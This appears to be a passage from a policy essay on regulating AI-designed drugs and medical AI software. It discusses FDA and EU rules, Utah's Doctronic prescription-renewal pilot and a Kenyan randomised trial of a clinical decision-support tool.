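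Teslo would shorten the final trials partly by using more surrogate endpoints, measurements that predict whether patients will benefit. A trial could measure bone density, for example, instead of waiting for fractures. This saves years, but it can hide harm if the surrogate is a bad one. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride made women's spines denser, yet the women who took it broke more bones elsewhere. Regulators need long trials to find out which surrogates to trust, and researchers spent 12 years on the case for bone density.

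Teslo wants the United States to adopt something like Australia's notification route for early trials, with expert ethics committees reviewing toxicology. This would help AI companies get human data sooner. But it would save them months in early development, and late-stage osteoporosis trials take years, so it wouldn't do much to make Amodei's one-year trial possible.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi expect sponsors to push for smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional trial of effectiveness at all. They want the FDA to state the uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, and to accept any evidence that resolves it. A near-copy of an approved biological drug may need no new trial of effectiveness, because laboratory comparisons can show that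 it is practically the same. But a drug for Alzheimer's disease that acts on a target nobody has tried in humans needs a real trial, even if the software predicts with high confidence that it will work.

This is a sensible test, and it is hardest to pass for the drugs that AI companies are proudest of. Before rentosertib, nobody had shown that blocking TNIK helps patients with scarred lungs, and outsiders don't know what Target Z is. A novel target could lead to a breakthrough, but it also makes surprises more likely. AI-designed drugs that act on well-known targets have a much better claim to lighter requirements, and so do similar drugs that chemists designed by hand.

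### Predicted toxicity in place of animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibodies and other drugs, partly with computer models that predict toxicity. These models compare a new molecule with thousands of others whose effects are known. This takes minutes, while animal studies take months, so the change would remove one of the main delays before a drug candidate is first tested in people.

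Animal tests are also often wrong. In 2000, Olson and colleagues examined 150 drugs that had harmed people in trials and found that 71% of the toxic effects had also appeared in animal tests. They couldn't count the drugs that were abandoned because of animal tests before anyone took them, so the survey doesn't show how many injuries those tests prevent.

Luechtefeld and colleagues reported in 2018 that their model predicted the results of nine kinds of animal safety test with about 87% accuracy, while repeating an animal test gave the same result about 81% of the time. But the model predicted effects on animals, mostly of ordinary chemicals such as those in household products. Even a perfect version would have wrongly predicted that TGN1412 was safe, because the antibody didn't harm the monkeys it was tested on.

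The girl's death in Shanghai supports keeping animal tests for new kinds of gene therapy. The monkeys developed liver damage, which was the right warning, and a model trained on ordinary pills would have been little use for predicting the effects of hundreds of trillions of viruses. For a pill that resembles many known drugs, a model together with tests on human cells may well do better than a second animal species. Regulators could find out by testing the software on old drugs whose effects on people were not in its training data, and publishing how many of the dangerous ones it misses. High overall accuracy isn't enough, because if one drug in 20 is dangerous, a model that labels every drug safe is right 95% of the time.

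In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks sponsors to show that an AI model is reliable for the particular question it is used to answer, with stronger proof where a mistake could hurt someone. The guidance doesn't cover software used only to help discover a drug, because the drug still has to pass the usual tests.

### Live data and AI reviewers

The FDA is also exploring trials in which software sends it results as they arrive, instead of months later in a report. An alert from such software helps only if someone reads it in time and has the power to stop the dosing. In Philadelphia, a program that compared participants' blood tests with the protocol could have alerted the FDA before Jesse Gelsinger's dose. Faster reporting might not have helped in Rennes, where the staff kept dosing although they knew that a volunteer was ill.

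A system that monitors everything will also raise false alarms. If it checks 100 measurements and each has a 1% chance of looking alarming by accident, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who receive one every day will soon stop taking them seriously. Checking repeatedly whether a drug works can also make a useless drug look effective. If researchers test such a drug for benefit five times during a trial and stop as soon as the result looks significant, their chance of wrongly concluding that it works rises from 5% to about 14%. The FDA should get safety data at once, but sponsors should have to decide in advance when anyone may look at the data on benefits.

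FDA reviewers already use AI. In June 2025 the agency gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help with reviews. An FDA official had said that in an earlier test, tasks that used to take three days took minutes. In July 2025 CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. The FDA said that staff did not have to use it. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but we have no published figure for how often Elsa makes such mistakes in real reviews.

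Omissions in a summary are more dangerous than invented studies, which a reviewer can catch by looking them up. A summary that leaves out a paragraph about liver enzymes looks the same as a summary of a file that never contained it. The FDA could measure how often the software misses problems by testing it on old applications that the agency put on clinical hold and counting how many of the problems it finds. Adding files that passed without a hold would show how often the software raises false alarms.

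If the software did well in such a test, it would be most useful as a second reader, which could help a short-staffed agency cope with the extra applications that AI produces. It would be a poor replacement for human reviewers, especially if sponsors use similar software. Suppose a sponsor's model and the FDA's model each miss one dangerous drug in ten. One dangerous drug in 100 would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten would if the models had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes.

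## Medical AI software and the countries where it is tried

An AI-designed drug has to pass clinical trials before anyone can sell it, but software that advises doctors often doesn't. A hospital can turn on an AI assistant and use it for every patient the same day, even if nobody has tested whether patients do better with it.

A developer can release software in 50 countries on the same day, without building a factory or shipping anything. A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but the developer of a medical assistant may replace the underlying model several times within four years, and each version may make different mistakes. If a trial takes two years to run and publish, its results may apply only to a version nobody uses any more. However, unlike a gene therapy, which can't be removed from a patient, dangerous software can be switched off everywhere within hours.

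### Which software counts as a medical device

The United States and the European Union both regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The maker's claims matter more than how people use the product, so neither usually regulates a general chatbot as a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

The United States also exempts much of the software that advises doctors. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the exemption to a 2016 law, which sets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a doctor's notes or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the reasons for its advice.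 Software for patients or their carers doesn't qualify.

The EU has no equivalent. Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat individual patients normally counts as a medical device there and usually needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, most of them private, that governments authorise to check devices. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, so Europe already has the conflict of interest that critics fear from the FDA's Expedited IND pilot.

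| Software | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reads scans or heart traces | Device | Device |
| Advises doctors from notes and shows its reasons | Usually exempt | Usually a device |
| Advises patients on their own treatment | Usually a device | Usually a device |
| Estimates blood pressure for general wellness | FDA usually leaves it alone if it meets certain conditions | Depends on what the maker claims |
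| General chatbot with no medical claims | Usually not a device | Usually not a device |

The FDA clears most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker often doesn't have to run a new study of whether patients benefit.

### The FDA's 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA changed how it interprets the American exemption. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options normally counted as a device. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the agency will no longer enforce the device rules against such software if the single recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

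This is sometimes reasonable. If a patient clearly needs one particular antibiotic, listing two worse ones doesn't help. But a list makes the doctor compare options, while a single answer is easier to accept without thinking. The tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement is called automation bias. Because the exemption assumes that a doctor will check the advice, anything that makes checking less likely weakens the case for the exemption.

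Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because the FDA kept many of its earlier policies. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) emphasises that more products can now be sold without prior FDA review. Both can be right, because the FDA can't remove conditions that Congress wrote into law but can decide how strictly to apply them.

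The way the FDA made the change is easier to criticise. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the agency didn't ask for public comment, as it usually does for more than minor changes. The National Law Review adds that the FDA loosened positions it had defended a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance. The administration had changed in between, and Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

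### Europe's postponed rules

In the EU, medical AI is subject to the AI Act as well as the device rules. The Act treats most AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk and adds requirements on matters such as training data and human oversight. These were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but amendments now in force, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The official reason for the delay is that the necessary technical standards were not ready.

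MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, had asked for the AI requirements to apply to devices only through the existing device rules (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Industrial AI was exempted after pressure from Germany, but medical devices were not.

The device makers have a point about duplication, since a second set of paperwork for the same product doesn't double the protection for patients. The postponement also leaves the device rules in place, so it doesn't exempt any medical AI from review. But patients will wait another year for any safeguards that the AI Act requires and the device rules don't.

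The dispute has moved to a separate reform of the device rules. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make these rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and must then agree on a text with the member states. The rules could therefore change again before the AI Act's requirements apply to any medical device.

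We have no evidence that either the US or the EU acted because the other had. Both wanted to reduce the regulatory burden on companies, which is reason enough to loosen rules but isn't in itself a race to the bottom.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

American states compete for AI companies more openly, through regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a government suspends particular rules for a named company for a limited time, under agreed conditions, to see what happens. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Zach Boyd, director of Utah's Office of AI Policy, says the state's sandboxes last one to three years and are open to products that current law forbids.

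In January 2026 Utah announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The AI questions the patient, checks for dangerous drug combinations and decides whether to renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, but not injections or controlled substances. It can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. State and federal law don't normally let software renew prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

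The pilot has three phases. In the first phase, a doctor must authorise every renewal. In the second, doctors will check 10% of the AI's decisions, and in the third, a random sample. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in the first phase.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and one or the other approved 97% of the renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because it covered only cases the first doctor had questioned. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, though the state has begun an independent review.

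If the same rates hold in the second phase, about 30 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommends would satisfy neither doctor. A 10% sample would catch three of them, and the other 27 would go ahead. Most would probably do little harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. But outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to fool the system. The AI also depends on what patients remember to mention, and in May the office examined whether to require access to their health records.

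Waiting for a doctor has risks too. Patients who run out of blood pressure pills may stop treatment, and Doctronic's founders argue that easier renewals would prevent some of the resulting deaths. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. Doctronic should then measure again how many renewals the system wrongly approves, since a more permissive system will usually make more of these mistakes.

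Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, whereas an ethics committee normally reviews a drug trial before the first patient joins. In April the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, but the state kept it running and set up a joint working group with the board.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". This is regulatory arbitrage, since the company went where the government would waive a rule. It needn't be harmful. Utah set conditions and published results, which is more than Próspera requires of a gene therapy company. The danger comes when several states offer similar waivers. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. If Utah required one more year of checking every renewal, another state could offer to skip it.

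No state is known to have done so yet. States could make it less likely by agreeing to use the same incident reports, independent reviewers and error rate that companies must reach before doctors stop checking every case. The FDA could set such a minimum nationally, but it seems to have chosen not to.

### Can a company dump its ethics along with its software?

"Ethics dumping" usually means exporting research that would be unacceptable at home. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024) apply the term to AI in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*. They argue that the powerful organisations behind AI shift ethical responsibility onto people who are not equipped for it, and they describe four ways this happens. Developers build their own values into systems that users can't inspect. People who draft ethics guidelines write principles too vague to follow. Hospitals and other institutions adopt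 AI without examining its risks, then leave their staff to supervise it. Governments design rules without consulting the people affected by them.

Most of their examples have little to do with exporting anything. One is OpenAI's decision not to put a hidden watermark in ChatGPT's text, after nearly 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. This leaves teachers and publishers to detect AI writing themselves, in the United States as much as anywhere else. Another is AuroraAI, a public services programme that the government of Finland, a rich country with strong institutions, developed for its own citizens. The programme set up its ethics board only after much of the work was done.

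Bélisle-Pipon and Victor recognise this difference, and describe AI ethics dumping as a spreading of burdens rather than a move to another country. But the original idea included a useful test of whether the sponsor's own country would allow the same study. That test no longer works if the term covers every unfair transfer of responsibility. They also accept that some transfers are necessary. A hospital has to rely on its doctors to use any tool sensibly, so we need another way to tell a fair transfer from an unfair one. A reasonable one is to ask whether the person given the responsibility has the time, information and authority to carry it.

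The American exemption for decision-support software often fails that test because it leaves the checking to a doctor who may have ten minutes for the patient and can't examine how the model works. The analogy fits medicine best on this point, which applies in both Boston and Nairobi.

Medical AI software can harm poorer countries in some of the same ways as drug trials. A company could test unfinished software where nobody will investigate a death, use the patients' data to improve it, and then sell it at a price their clinics can't afford. A model trained mostly on records from rich countries may also miss diseases that are common elsewhere. But testing software doesn't require a population of untreated patients, as the placebo trials of AZT did, and developers often release it in their own country on the same day as abroad. Poor countries may therefore be harmed more by using software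 that nobody has checked for their patients than by being the first to use it.

Software also poses a danger that drug trials don't, because an update to a popular model can introduce the same mistake into thousands of clinics overnight.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers an assistant called AI Consult. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they typed, and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found.

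*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study by OpenAI and Penda, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI tool. The results looked promising, though fewer errors may not lead to better health for patients.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested such a system in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised the clinical officers instead of the patients, because an officer could apply what they had learned from the AI to patients meant to be treated without it. Researchers telephoned patients after three and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which patients' officers had used the AI, decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing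 emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the group treated without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial found no clear benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

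Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the AI. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents. But the trial found no improvement in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, or in how officers managed high blood pressure.

Part of the explanation may be that officers often didn't follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel considered their decision justified in only 284 cases. Automation bias was evidently not the main problem. The American exemption relies on clinicians to catch bad advice, but if they reject good advice this often, we can't assume they will do so reliably.

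### Was the Kenyan trial ethics dumping?

The trial had far more oversight than many of the studies that led to the term "ethics dumping". A Kenyan ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission approved it. Patients gave written consent, and an independent board reviewed safety and could recommend stopping the trial. The Kenyan medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its scope, so no device regulator examined it. The FDA might well have reached the same conclusion, because the tool advises professionals based on their notes. An American clinic could probably have introduced it without a trial.

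The study also passes the tests that the surfactant plan failed. It addressed a local shortage of doctors, and the control group received the clinics' usual care, so nobody went without a proven treatment. Researchers in Kenya helped design and lead it.

Penda's patients may get better care from a tool that costs almost nothing per visit, and OpenAI gains a customer and evidence it can use elsewhere. But OpenAI controls the model, so it could raise the price or withdraw the version that Penda tested. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded and the American non-profit PATH sponsored. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

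On balance, this was closer to the opposite of ethics dumping, because Kenya produced a kind of evidence that richer countries often don't ask for before using similar tools. Oversight afterwards is the weak point, since with no device regulator in charge, nobody clearly has a duty to check the next version of the model or keep counting injuries. The clinics were also private, urban and regularly audited, so rural public clinics may not get the same results.

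### Simulated cases and real patients

These results are modest compared with those from simulated cases, in which researchers give an AI a written description of a patient and ask what is wrong or what to do. Agweyu and colleagues cite comparisons of this kind in which language models matched or beat clinicians on some tasks, such as diagnosis or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI also says the best models often outperform experts at diagnostic reasoning, but acknowledges a gap between what models can do and how clinics use them.

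The two kinds of evidence are compatible because they measure different things. A simulated case tests whether an AI working alone can reach the right answer when someone has already written down the relevant facts. In Kenya, the AI had only what an officer had typed, the officer could ignore its advice, and about 98% of patients treated without the AI had no treatment failure.

An AI that flags most serious mistakes can still prevent few treatment failures. As a rough example, suppose officers make a serious mistake in 10% of visits, the AI flags 80% of those mistakes, officers correct half of the flagged ones, and one uncorrected mistake in ten leads to a treatment failure. The AI then prevents four failures per 1,000 patients. To detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 16, researchers would need about 26,000 patients in each group, assuming, as the Kenyan researchers did, that patients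 of the same officer tend to have similar results.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one would probably give better advice. But because most of the red alerts were already sound, much of the remaining gain depends on getting clinicians to act on them, which simulated cases can't measure.

### What a regulator could ask for before release

Simulated cases are still a good first test, because nobody gets hurt and a developer can run thousands of them in a day. They should include the diseases and medicines of the country where the software will be used, and regulators should keep some cases secret so that developers can't train on them.

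Next, a clinic could run the software on real visits without showing anyone its advice, then compare the advice with what later happened to the patients. This would reveal dangerous recommendations before a clinician could follow them. It would also show how well the software handles incomplete notes, which tests on tidy simulated cases can miss.

If the software passes, the regulator could require a randomised introduction, in which some clinicians get it a few months before others. This delays access for some patients, but large hospital chains often introduce software in stages anyway, and their electronic records already contain much of the necessary data. A tool that renews prescriptions without a doctor needs such a trial, though one that drafts referral letters doesn't. Utah could still run the trial by randomly assigning some patients to the ordinary process.

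Repeating all this for every update would be impractical. A developer could instead agree in advance on which changes it may make and which tests each new version must pass, as the FDA already allows for AI devices. The tests should cover every dangerous mistake that earlier versions made with real patients. If a new version fails a test, the clinics should keep using the old one until the developer fixes the problem.
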